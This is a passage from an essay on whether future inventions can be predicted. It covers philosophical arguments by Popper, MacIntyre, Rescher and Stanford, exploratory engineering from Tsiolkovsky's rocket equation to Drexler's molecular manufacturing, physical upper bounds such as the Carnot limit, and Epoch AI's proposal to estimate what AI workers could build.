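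Mathematicians also make such predictions without any program. According to a well-known story, David Hilbert told an audience in about 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that the youngest people present might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that nobody in the room would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental (meaning it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The proof about 2^√2 came about ten years later, Fermat's last theorem was proved in the 1990s, and Hilbert died without seeing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He got the order badly wrong, but it wasn't illogical to try to predict it.

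MacIntyre also concludes that nobody could have rationally predicted the theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, and therefore that nobody could have predicted the later work on computers that depended on it. But Hilbert had publicly posed the problem in 1928, and Church solved it independently at about the same time as Turing. A well-informed observer in 1935 could reasonably have expected somebody to settle it soon. Even if the theorem was unpredictable, building a computer didn't require it. The German engineer Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer running by 1941, apparently without having read Turing's paper.

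### Questions that nobody can ask yet

In *The problem of future knowledge* (*Mind & Society*, 2012), Rescher applies the argument to questions as well as answers. Science advances partly by creating new concepts, and people need those concepts to frame the next questions. For example, the owner of an ancient sword couldn't have asked whether it contained carbon or conducted electricity, because he had no concept of carbon or electrical conduction. Similarly, we can't list the questions that scientists will be working on in the distant future.

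Rescher also says that ancient scientists could not have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them about it. But he grants elsewhere that Aristotle could have understood modern genetics by learning our science from the basics. The ancients, like the physicist of 1890 who would have rejected the atomic bomb, lacked facts that they could have learned.

The argument also applies better to science than to technology. Engineers often use new science to do things that people have wanted for thousands of years. An ancient Greek couldn't have asked how penicillin stops a bacterium from building its cell wall, but he could have asked for something to stop a wound from festering. A forecaster can list many of these wants without using any future concepts. The list will be incomplete because inventions also create new wants, such as faster downloads, which nobody wanted in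 1800.

Rescher accepts some forecasts of science. He sees no difficulty in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, as long as we don't try to say what its content will be. He adds that more detailed forecasts are generally less secure. If you think a tree is about 25 feet tall, you can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Likewise, we can say with confidence that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, but not how.

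His claim that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is goes too far. He partly makes it true by definition, because he counts unpredictability as a component of importance. If we measure importance by effects on people's lives, the aeroplane is an obvious counterexample. Even one of his own examples points the other way. He quotes the physicist Robert Millikan, who thought it highly improbable that there was much usable energy in atoms. But Millikan wrote this after the chemist Frederick Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs, so somebody had already foreseen roughly what Millikan dismissed. (Rescher dates Soddy's book to 1950, but it came out in 1920.)

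He also tells how Louis Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of cholera. They fell ill and recovered, and when he later injected them with a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. Pasteur didn't foresee the experiment, but a doctor of 1850 could have guessed that other diseases might have a similar remedy, because Edward Jenner had begun protecting people from smallpox with the milder cowpox in 1796.

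### Predictors who already have the idea

Peter Urbach, a philosopher of science, asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Besides the difficulties above, Popper's argument about the predictor and MacIntyre's about the wheel can both be avoided if someone other than the inventor makes the forecast.

Someone who already has an idea can predict, without contradiction, that others will discover it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of encryption in which the key for locking a message can be public. The agency kept the method secret. Four years later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method and published it. In 1974, Cocks could have predicted their discovery down to the equations because he already knew the method.

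Knowing how an invention works doesn't tell you when others will build it. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, thought another country could catch up with the United States on the atomic bomb in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb, thought the Soviet Union would need about 20 years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with some help from spies. Bush and Conant were close and Groves was not, though all three knew how a bomb worked.

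MacIntyre's reply, of sorts, is that an observer can't predict his own future decisions, so he doesn't know how his actions will affect the people he is watching and can't fully predict what they will do. McDonough describes such an effect in Marx's case, where capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would collapse and change their behaviour to prevent it. But Marx published his forecast, whereas an observer who keeps quiet, as GCHQ did, may have almost no effect on what other people discover.

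If no human has had an idea, no human is in Cocks's position of being able to predict it in detail. The impossibility therefore depends on who is predicting. A civilisation that had already invented everything we are going to invent could watch us and describe our future machines without paradox.

### The wheel and the Moon rocket

An example from another part of MacIntyre's argument helps explain what a forecaster inside humanity can still do. A chess player and his identical twin always make the same moves in the same endgames. The player is wondering whether to move his knight or his bishop when someone mentions that his brother faced the same position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not whether it will be the knight or the bishop, so whether he can predict his move depends on how he has to describe it.

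Similarly, a Stone Age hunter could have predicted, without inventing anything, that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. The prediction would have come true if people had tamed oxen but never made a wheel, so it would have been little help to a craftsman.

A useful description of the wheel is almost the invention itself. If someone tells you to put a load on a rod and fix a disc to each end, you know most of what you need. But the axle also has to fit loosely enough to turn and tightly enough not to wobble, which is hard to achieve with stone tools. MacIntyre's Stone Age man has invented the wheel as an idea, but he can't yet carry anything on it. Having the idea also doesn't determine how people will use it. People in ancient Mexico made small clay animals on wheels but, as far as we know, no carts, probably in part because they had no oxen or horses to pull them.

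A Moon rocket is very different. In 1865 Jules Verne had three men leave for the Moon from Florida, as the three men of Apollo 11 did in 1969, but he fired them out of an enormous cannon, which would have killed them at once. A better-informed writer in 1900 could have said that people would go in a vessel that throws hot gas backwards and carries its own oxygen to burn the fuel. He could have defended this with known physics, and Tsiolkovsky published calculations for a liquid-fuelled rocket only three years later.

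That description is correct, but nobody could have built the rocket from it. The first stage of the Saturn V, which launched the Apollo crews, burned about 13 tonnes of propellant a second, and engineers had to pump it into the engines without letting them melt. In early versions of the engines, the burning gas became so unstable that it wrecked them. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines until they had a design in which the burning steadied again after the blast. Describing the wheel nearly amounts to inventing it, but the writer of 1900 could have foreseen the Moon rocket without solving any of these problems, and so without inventing it.

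Some of the missing parts also depended on ideas that nobody had in 1900. Apollo's guidance computer used integrated circuits, which engineers could design only with the help of quantum physics. But the writer of 1900 only had to expect that engineers would find some way to steer, and there were several. Ground stations did much of Apollo's navigation by tracking the spacecraft with radio, and the astronauts carried a sextant in case they had to navigate home themselves. So an unpredictable part need not make the whole rocket unpredictable, though it should by the reasoning that MacIntyre applies to Turing's theorem.

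### What has been proved

We can still conclude that if nobody in a group has had an idea before a certain date, nobody in that group can have stated it in full before then. This is true of any idea and any group, however clever its members. But they may still know that someone will solve the problem, roughly when, and by what general principle, and they may describe part of the solution correctly. The result rules out only the most detailed forecasts, which almost nobody tries to make.

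The same is true of ideas that don't matter. Nobody can predict all the words of next year's most popular song without writing the song, yet no one thinks this makes next year especially mysterious. The same logic applies to a new source of energy, so we can't use it to tell whether the unpredictable ideas ahead of us are mostly important or mostly trivial.

We also can't use the result to work out how many such inventions there are. It holds equally in a world where people have a million great inventions still to make and in one where they have a single small one, because in both they can't state in full an idea they haven't had. So it gives us no reason to think we live in the first world. Rescher similarly argues that we can estimate how much gold remains undiscovered because we know the size of the Earth, but we can't estimate how much knowledge remains undiscovered because we don't know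 how much there is to know.

Rescher nevertheless expects major changes in science to continue. He rejects the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's view that later discoveries would matter less and less. Peirce had noticed that an early chemist could make great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own time could not match them. Rescher answers that new concepts keep overturning what scientists thought they had established. He may be right, but his argument rests on history, not logic, and he makes it conditional on the future being "anything like the past". He also points out that having no reason to expect a theory to change is different from having a reason to expect that it won't. That is true, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect a change either.

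Even a useful discovery may change little if a more familiar method already does the job, as in the earlier example of energy storage. Nobody in 1850 could have designed a light-emitting diode (LED), which uses at most a quarter of the electricity that a filament bulb needs for the same light. But by the time LEDs arrived, filament bulbs had already lit homes for most of a century.

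## Can physics show what is possible before anyone can build it?

People have sometimes shown that a machine was possible decades before anyone could build it, even though nobody can describe a future invention in full without already having the idea. They can also show that some machines will never exist. These arguments start from well-tested physical laws, so they don't depend on guessing what people will discover next.

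### Designs that nobody can build yet

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *The Once & Future Nano King* (McCray, 2013) recounts that Drexler called his work exploratory engineering, by which he meant designing things that obey the laws of physics and chemistry but we can't build yet. The purpose of these designs, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010), is to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas ordinary engineers design a product in order to make it.

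Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, describe a cautious way to work out what future technology could do. The designer may assume tools that nobody has yet, but she must avoid any material or effect that scientists don't understand well. She picks simple designs because they are easy to analyse, even if cleverer ones would perform better, and she leaves wide margins for error. If she calculates that a fibre can hold 50 tonnes, give or take 10, and her design needs it to hold only 5, she doesn't have to know the exact figure. The result is a lower bound, a level of performance that future engineers should be able to reach and will probably beat.

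Engineers can tolerate more ignorance than scientists can. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* reproduces passages from a later book by Drexler, in which he points out that if scientists have several plausible theories, all but one must be wrong, whereas an engineer with several plausible designs needs only one that works. His favourite example is protein design. Designers can choose proteins that fold unusually predictably and ignore the difficult ones, so they don't first need to predict how natural proteins fold, as biologists had assumed they would.

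Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excludes wormholes from the method because the theory behind them is too new, and much better long-range weather forecasts because they would need new science. He also says the method is meant to show that something can happen, not that it will.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the standard example. A rocket speeds up by throwing gas backwards, and it has to carry all of that gas with it. Each kilogram thrown out adds a little speed, and later kilograms add more because the rocket has become lighter. Adding up all these small gains gives

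Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, v_e is the speed of the escaping gas, m0 is the mass at launch, m1 is the mass once the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm.

A rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces gas that leaves the rocket at about 4.4 km/s. The mass ratio m0/m1 is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so out of every 8.5 tonnes on the launch pad, 7.5 are fuel. If the gas leaves at only 1 km/s, roughly the exhaust speed of a gunpowder rocket, the ratio is about 12,000. A one-tonne spacecraft would need about 12,000 tonnes of gunpowder, and the one tonne would have to include the casing that holds it.

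Tsiolkovsky optimistically assumed that the gas would leave at 5.7 km/s, but no hydrogen engine has got much above 4.5 km/s. With his figure, the mass ratio is 5.2 instead of 8.5. His conclusion didn't depend on the difference, because engineers can build a rocket that is seven-eighths fuel.

Rockets with weaker fuels need more than one stage. Burning kerosene gives an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s and a mass ratio of 23, which leaves 4.4% of the launch mass for everything except fuel. If tanks and engines take up 8%, a single-stage rocket can't reach orbit. A two-stage rocket can, if each stage supplies half of the speed and the lower one is dropped when it is empty. Each stage then has a mass ratio of 4.8, so 21% of its starting mass remains after the burn. Subtracting 8% for tanks and engines leaves 13% for whatever that stage carries. The final payload is 13% of 13%, or about 1.7% of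 the launch mass, which is small but useful.

Someone could have done all these calculations in 1910. In a 2009 post quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, Drexler says that engineers who studied the matter in the early 20th century were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. They couldn't build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics and could estimate how strong and heavy a big aluminium structure would be.

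*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, notes that Tsiolkovsky published 41 years before the first rocket reached space, and that he calculated that solid fuels like gunpowder would not be good enough. He was right about gunpowder, but chemists later made much better solid fuels, and in 1970 Japan launched its first satellite on a rocket that used only solid fuel. Tsiolkovsky needed just one good enough fuel to show that space travel was possible, but to rule out solid fuels he would have needed to know about all of them, including those nobody had made yet.

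### Clarke's relay stations

Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that satellites could relay radio and television around the world. The higher a satellite is, the longer it takes to go round the Earth. Newton's laws relate the radius *r* of a circular orbit to the time *T* for one circuit by r³ = GMT²/4π², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the Earth. If *T* is the time the Earth takes to turn once, *r* is about 42,200 km, which is 35,800 km above the ground. A satellite at that height over the equator stays above the same spot. Its view spans about 160 degrees of longitude along the equator, so three satellites spaced 120 degrees apart cover nearly everything except the regions around the poles.

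Epoch AI estimates that Clarke was about 19 years early. The first satellite to stay above one spot in this way, Syncom 3, was launched in 1964. It weighed about 40 kg and carried no crew, whereas Clarke had imagined large space stations with living quarters for crews, supplied by a regular rocket service. When he wrote, radio sets used glass valves that burned out and needed replacing. The transistor arrived two years later, and Clarke later included it in his list of inventions that nobody had foreseen.

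He got the orbit exactly right and the equipment badly wrong, but the error did no harm because the real equipment turned out better than he had assumed. If a designer uses only well-established facts, a missing fact is much less likely to invalidate a demonstration that something is possible than a claim that something is impossible, such as Comte's claim about the stars.

### Machines that position molecules

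Drexler applied the same approach to factories in *Nanosystems* (1992). He analysed machines far smaller than a cell that would make objects by bringing reactive molecules together at precisely chosen positions, which he later called atomically precise manufacturing. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's claims about what is feasible. A device could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and perform over a million operations a second. A system of these devices could assemble a kilogram of material in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and could double the stock of production equipment in the same time.

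A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device adding a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble them. Finishing within 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so the plan depends on machines that make more machines.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He thought a machine would have to hold about ten atoms at once to control a reaction, and its fingers, also made of atoms, wouldn't fit in so small a space. Atoms would also tend to stick to the fingers holding them. Drexler answered that experimenters had already moved and placed single atoms, and that a working tip might need only about three atoms. He also denied having proposed such fingers. He told Open Philanthropy that building things "atom by atom"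 was an inaccurate popular version of his idea. His machines would push molecules into position and leave the bonding to ordinary chemistry.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the last round of the argument. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley had by then accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome (the structure in cells that builds proteins) could do precise chemistry. He now objected that they work only in water, which would severely limit what they could make. Drexler replied that some enzymes work in other liquids too.

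Drexler made the stronger case in the argument about fingers, but refuting one argument that a machine is impossible doesn't show that it is possible. The ribosome gives him only limited support. It shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions, but in bacteria it adds only about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein, while Drexler needs a million operations a second.

Drexler's proposal also depends on very low error rates. *Nanosystems* includes a design for a mechanical arm of about 4 million atoms. If each operation places one atom and one in a million fails, the average arm has four faults and fewer than one arm in fifty is perfect. With one error in a billion, more than 99% are perfect. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, accepted that the theoretical calculations could be done, but said that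 nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems would eventually attain. It recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theoretical models.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) describes the committee's recommendations as favourable. That is fair in that the committee called for experiments and didn't treat Smalley's objections as decisive. But a lower bound is only as reliable as its least reliable estimate, and the committee wouldn't vouch for several of the estimates Drexler relied on.

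### What people have built since

Experimenters have taken some early steps. In 1990 Don Eigler at IBM reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to four degrees above absolute zero. Those atoms were only resting on the surface. In 2003 a Japanese group came closer to Drexler's idea by using the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back.

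Rintamaki divides the path into five stages: any chemistry driven by mechanical positioning, a three-dimensional structure made that way, motors, assemblers, and an object large enough to see. He thinks the Japanese experiment was good evidence for the first stage. By 2024 nobody had published a motor or an assembler made by this method. Rintamaki is sympathetic to Drexler and was planning his own experiments, but he says the book's mathematics only "seems to work enough to be interesting". He will remain sceptical about the last stage until he sees it.

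Drexler had always expected a different starting point, protein design. In 1981 he wrote that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery. In 2024 he described forty years of disappointing progress, followed by sudden success once researchers applied deep learning. David Baker shared that year's Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing proteins by computer. His laboratory had already made proteins that fit together like a wheel on an axle, though the wheel moved only because heat jostled it at random. Drexler himself says that a long chain of developments remains.

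Rintamaki blames the slow progress on Drexler's dispute with Smalley, after which American funding went almost entirely to other kinds of small-scale chemistry and few scientists wanted to be associated with Drexler's kind. Drexler wrote in 2013 that the greatest obstacles were institutional and informational, not technical. This is probably partly right, since we can learn little from a lack of results if hardly anyone has tried. But the work was hard even with funding. A British research council funded experiments on positioning atoms, and many well-funded scientists worked on protein design for their own reasons.

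In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows the factories described in *Nanosystems*, and he thinks the book contains little that is likely to be very wrong. But he argues that we can learn almost nothing from the physics about when those factories will arrive. It is equally consistent with progress at today's rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. Drexler nevertheless writes as though advanced nanotechnology might appear suddenly, because the finished factories would work fast. Hanson replies that jets can circle the world quickly, but this didn't allow the first industrial nation to take over the world.

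Hanson guessed that people had covered 10 to 30% of the distance in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, and thought one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his figures imply a somewhat shorter wait of about 60 to 240 years. He asked for better estimates. A reader replied that his estimate assumes human minds will do the work.

### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that speculation of this kind could mislead people even if every calculation was right. In a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, he complained that writers start with a hypothetical and then forget that it is one. Someone might reasonably say that if we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But before long, anyone who doubts that the treatment is coming is accused of letting people die. Nordmann objected that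 this treats an imagined future as a present duty and takes attention away from existing problems that need it.

The technical sections of *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* claim only lower bounds on what future factories could do. In the preface, however, Dennis Pamlin writes that the question "is no longer whether there will be a revolution", and he expects the changes in less than a generation. A lower bound supports neither statement. Drexler has often been more careful. *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of one of his lectures, says only that the method could answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

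Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied to this kind of criticism in 2008. She argued that if ethicists refused to discuss anything speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work was heading. In her view, ethicists should focus on whatever matters most, which isn't always what is most likely or most immediate.

Roache's and Nordmann's positions can be combined. As Roache says, a technology with a 5% chance of arriving this century may deserve a lot of thought if its effects would be enormous, just as people insure their houses against fire without believing they will burn down. But someone who slips into treating the 5% as a certainty will give the technology twenty times the weight it should have, and Nordmann is right that this is easy to do.

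### Limits on every design

Lower bounds give a minimum for what future machines can do. We need upper bounds to know how far machines no one has imagined might surpass ours, and some laws of physics set such bounds for every possible design.

Take the air conditioner again. It removes heat Q_c from a room at temperature T_c and does so by using an amount of work *W*, usually electricity. All that energy ends up outside, at temperature T_h, so the heat released there is Q_c + W. The second law of thermodynamics requires that (Q_c + W)/T_h be at least as large as Q_c/T_c. Rearranging gives

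Q_c/W ≤ T_c/(T_h − T_c)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. This is the Carnot limit, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot. If the room is at 295 K (22°C) and the air outside is at 313 K (40°C), the limit is 295/18, or about 16. A cooler can move at most 16 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

The derivation doesn't depend on compressors, coils or fluids, so it also holds for coolers that nobody has imagined. A good air conditioner today might remove 4 units of heat per unit of electricity in such weather. Our descendants may have a machine that works on a principle we wouldn't recognise, but it would still need at least about a quarter as much electricity to do the same job. We can therefore calculate the most that future coolers could improve on ours without knowing how they would work.

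The limit of 16 applies only to machines that release their heat into hot air. In 2014 researchers at Stanford described a rooftop panel that stayed about 5°C cooler than the surrounding air in full sunshine and used no electricity. It reflects nearly all the sunlight and gives off heat at wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere into space. It doesn't break the second law, because outer space is far colder than any house and the heat flows there by itself. Someone who had calculated the limit correctly could still have been surprised by the panel.

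Computers have a similar limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. *Nanosystems* describes logic gates that release less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switch, which is possible because a gate can switch without erasing anything. When we use an upper bound, we should take the most care in checking whether future engineers could get what they want in a way the bound doesn't cover.

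### Is everyday physics complete?

All these bounds assume that the laws of physics are right as we know them. Physicists have been overconfident before. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, said it seemed probable that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had been firmly established. Physicists discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896. People who expect more such surprises can point to a long run of them, though Laplace's rule is a crude way to turn that record into a probability.

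The physicist Sean Carroll has argued since 2010 that we completely know the laws governing everyday life, meaning the behaviour of the atoms in tables, air conditioners and people. His argument relies on quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles. Under this theory, if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, colliding an electron with its antiparticle can create the unknown particle. The more strongly the particle interacts with ordinary matter, the more often such collisions should produce it. Physicists have run these collisions for decades, so any particle they have missed must interact with ordinary matter too weakly, or be too heavy or too short-lived, to affect daily life. Sensitive experiments with weights and lasers rule out new long-range forces in much the same way.

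Michelson had no argument like that. He could say that known physics worked well, but not where an undiscovered force would have shown up. Physicists in 1894 also plainly didn't understand ordinary matter, since they couldn't explain why each element gives off its own colours or what kept the Sun burning. Today's obvious gaps, such as dark matter and the first moments of the universe, are mostly remote from anything an engineer could put in a machine. Carroll's argument assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework, but the theory has passed an enormous number of tests at the energies that matter here. His argument is strong evidence that nobody will build a cooler that beats the Carnot limit, and fairly strong evidence against antigravity.

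But we can know the laws that atoms obey without knowing what atoms can do. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance at about 35 K, and within a year others had found one that does so above 90 K. Many experts had expected that no material could do this above around 30 K. The ceramics consist of ordinary atoms that obey the laws Carroll has in mind, yet nobody had predicted them, and physicists still disagree about how they work. Semmelweis's colleagues also lacked knowledge of germs rather than of fundamental physics.

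Even if Carroll is entirely right, we might still fail the recognition test for many future designs, because the facts we lack could come from chemistry, biology or materials science. His argument gives us more reason to trust the upper bounds, but it doesn't help us much in predicting how close to them people will get, or by what means.

### Probes and the empty sky

If far more powerful technology is possible, another civilisation may already have it. Epoch AI describes a calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford, about probes that could land in another star system, copy themselves from local material and send the copies onward. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a method for taking a planet apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Decades would be enough because the machinery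 would build more machinery, and if the amount doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in thirty years.

The energy budget relies on ordinary physics, but the probe falls short of Drexler's standard for a conservative design. Bacteria prove that something can copy itself from simple ingredients, but not that a machine could cross intergalactic space for millions of years, land on an unfamiliar rock and still work.

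Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in roughly a million years, plus time for stops. Many of its stars are billions of years older than the Sun. Yet astronomers have found no probes and no sign of engineering around other stars, which is some evidence that such projects are harder than they seem.

An empty sky is stronger evidence against the probes being feasible if civilisations are common. Suppose we start with even odds that the probes are feasible. If they aren't, we will certainly see an empty sky. If they are, suppose there is still a 60% chance of an empty sky, because other civilisations may be rare or may prefer to stay at home. Seeing nothing then lowers the chance that probes are feasible from 50% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If we think civilisations are so rare that the 60% should be 95%, the chance drops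 only to about 49%. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that we might never have evolved if probes had settled the Earth long ago.

Even the larger drop would apply only to technologies that astronomers could see from Earth. A cure for ageing, or a factory that positions molecules, might be common throughout the galaxy without our knowing.

### Adding assumptions about AI

Some writers on AI expect machines to develop technologies like these very soon. An Epoch AI essay quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a huge population of superhuman AI systems would probably invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The essay accepts as plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had taken over AI research, but criticizes how little work has been done to estimate how difficult these technologies would be.

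The July 2026 essay proposes combining exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would choose a technology, define it concretely, and state what the AI workers can do. For instance, she might assume that each one matches a human remote worker and needs the computing power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. She would then estimate how long the AI workers would take or what resources they would use, and see how the answer changes if they think a hundred times faster. The essay reports only one known public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

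Economists already estimate how much advanced AI might increase output, but the essay argues that these figures are a poor guide to what people could build or do. Even if we knew that output would grow a hundredfold, we wouldn't know whether anyone would have left the solar system or made a biological weapon. The essay answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting that we begin with AI workers no better than human experts, since smarter ones could build anything these workers could.

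Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are its two success stories, but the essay admits that it selected them to make its point and that the record might look "far less rosy" if we could see all the failures. One failure is the starship that the physicist Robert Bussard proposed in 1960, which would scoop up hydrogen from space and use it as fuel for nuclear fusion. Because the ship would not have to carry its own fuel, Tsiolkovsky's equation did not limit it, and science fiction writers loved the idea. But in 1978 another analyst calculated that the gas would radiate away far more energy than the fusion supplied. Drexler's rules would have excluded the design from the start, because nobody knew how to make that kind of fusion work in an engine. This case supports the rules, but we would need many more cases, chosen without knowing how they turned out, to say how reliable cautious designers are.

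Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something was possible, whereas Epoch AI wants to know how long it would take. Nobody could have derived 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's equation, because it doesn't cover how many engines would fail during development. Suppose a project needs ten years of thinking and five years of tests that have to be done one after another. If AI workers think a hundred times faster, the thinking shrinks to about five weeks, but the whole project still takes just over five years. To finish sooner, they would have to run the tests at the same time, speed them up or find designs that need fewer of them. Epoch AI's estimate would therefore need figures for how many tests a technology requires and how long each one takes, which people like Tsiolkovsky had no reason to collect.

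## Can the chance of an unimagined technology be estimated?

Physical laws limit how far unimagined machines could surpass ours, but we can't infer from them how likely people are to invent one. Popper's argument doesn't settle that either, since it rules out only fully describing an idea before anyone has it. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Perhaps a forecaster could similarly estimate how often new kinds of technology appear without being able to describe the next one.

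### Room for "something else"

Suppose we ask a forecaster how most people will cool their houses in 2126. She gives 60% to better compressors and 30% to rooftop panels that send heat into space. She gives the remaining 10% to the *catch-all hypothesis*, that the answer is not on her list.

Her probabilities have to add up to 100%, so leaving out the catch-all would mean being certain that she had thought of everything. But the catch-all makes her probabilities hard to update when new evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100% again. Suppose a big manufacturer closes its compressor laboratory. She puts the chance of that at 1% if compressors are going to win and 4% if panels are, but she can't say how likely the closure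 would be if the winner were something she has never thought of. The catch-all drops from 10% to about 0.6% if she guesses 0.1%, and jumps to about 74% if she guesses 50%.

She can still compare the two methods on her list. Panels started out half as likely as compressors and are now twice as likely, whatever she guesses about the catch-all. But even this comparison may change once someone names a new possibility. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call learning of a new possibility "awareness growth". They examine a proposed rule, Reverse Bayesianism, under which people keep the ratios between their old probabilities when this happens, and conclude that no rule of this kind holds in general. If our forecaster hears about a paint that does the panels' job at a tenth of the cost, she should lower her probability for panels, but she may have no reason to change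 her mind about compressors.

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all covering every possibility missing from your list makes sense. Defining it would mean subtracting your list from the set of all possibilities, which nobody has access to. They prefer a *subjective catch-all*, which covers only what a person suspects she has left out. People already reason with vague possibilities like this. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for an unusual incident on the road without listing specific ones, such as a collision or a swooping magpie.

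### Theories that nobody had thought of

We can judge how big the catch-all should be by how often the right answer has been missing from the list before. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had, and their successors have replaced it with one that the old evidence supported about as well but that nobody had conceived of at the time. He concluded that our own theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too.

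Heredity is one of his main examples. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to offspring. Darwin doesn't seem to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, an idea that Francis Galton and August Weismann developed within a few decades.

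According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, most past theories turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Stanford's version is about theorists instead of theories, as Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*. One reply to the older argument is that today's theories have passed much harder tests. This reply is weaker against Stanford's version, because the people thinking up the alternatives have the same kind of minds as before. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Stanford writes that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious alternatives.

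Stanford's critics reply that science does not depend on any single mind, since Galton thought of the idea that Darwin missed. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two answers to this objection and finds both inadequate. He adds that Stanford gives no evidence that the theories scientists accept now are likely to have unconceived alternatives. This demand seems too strict if it means evidence about particular theories, since an alternative we could point to would no longer be unconceived. But it is fair to ask whether a field with thousands of competing researchers misses as much as a few Victorian naturalists did.

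Mizrahi argues that Stanford's argument undermines itself. Philosophers have also repeatedly failed to think of good objections to their own views, so by Stanford's reasoning there is probably an unconceived objection to his, and nobody should believe it. This works against anyone who rejects a theory merely because an idea might be missing, but not against someone who only lowers her confidence from 100% to 90%. She can lower her confidence in Stanford's argument by the same amount and still keep a catch-all for ideas nobody has thought of.

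Magnus (2009) partly defends Stanford. He thinks unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short when it does, but he thinks they give us reason to doubt only some theories. If so, the catch-all should get a higher probability in some fields than in others, and a single figure for all of science would be misleading.

The number of theories that scientists failed to conceive of is also a poor guide to the number of technologies they missed. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet engineers could still plan a trip to the Moon with Newton's equations. And the discovery that some ceramics carry electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures surprised everyone, but it didn't overturn any fundamental law.

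### Deciding with a gap in the list

Steele and Stefánsson are more interested in making decisions with an incomplete list than in completing it. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale, so a government considering it would expect side effects it can't yet name. They draw a table with a column for each outcome the government can describe and a last column, headed by two question marks, for those it can't.

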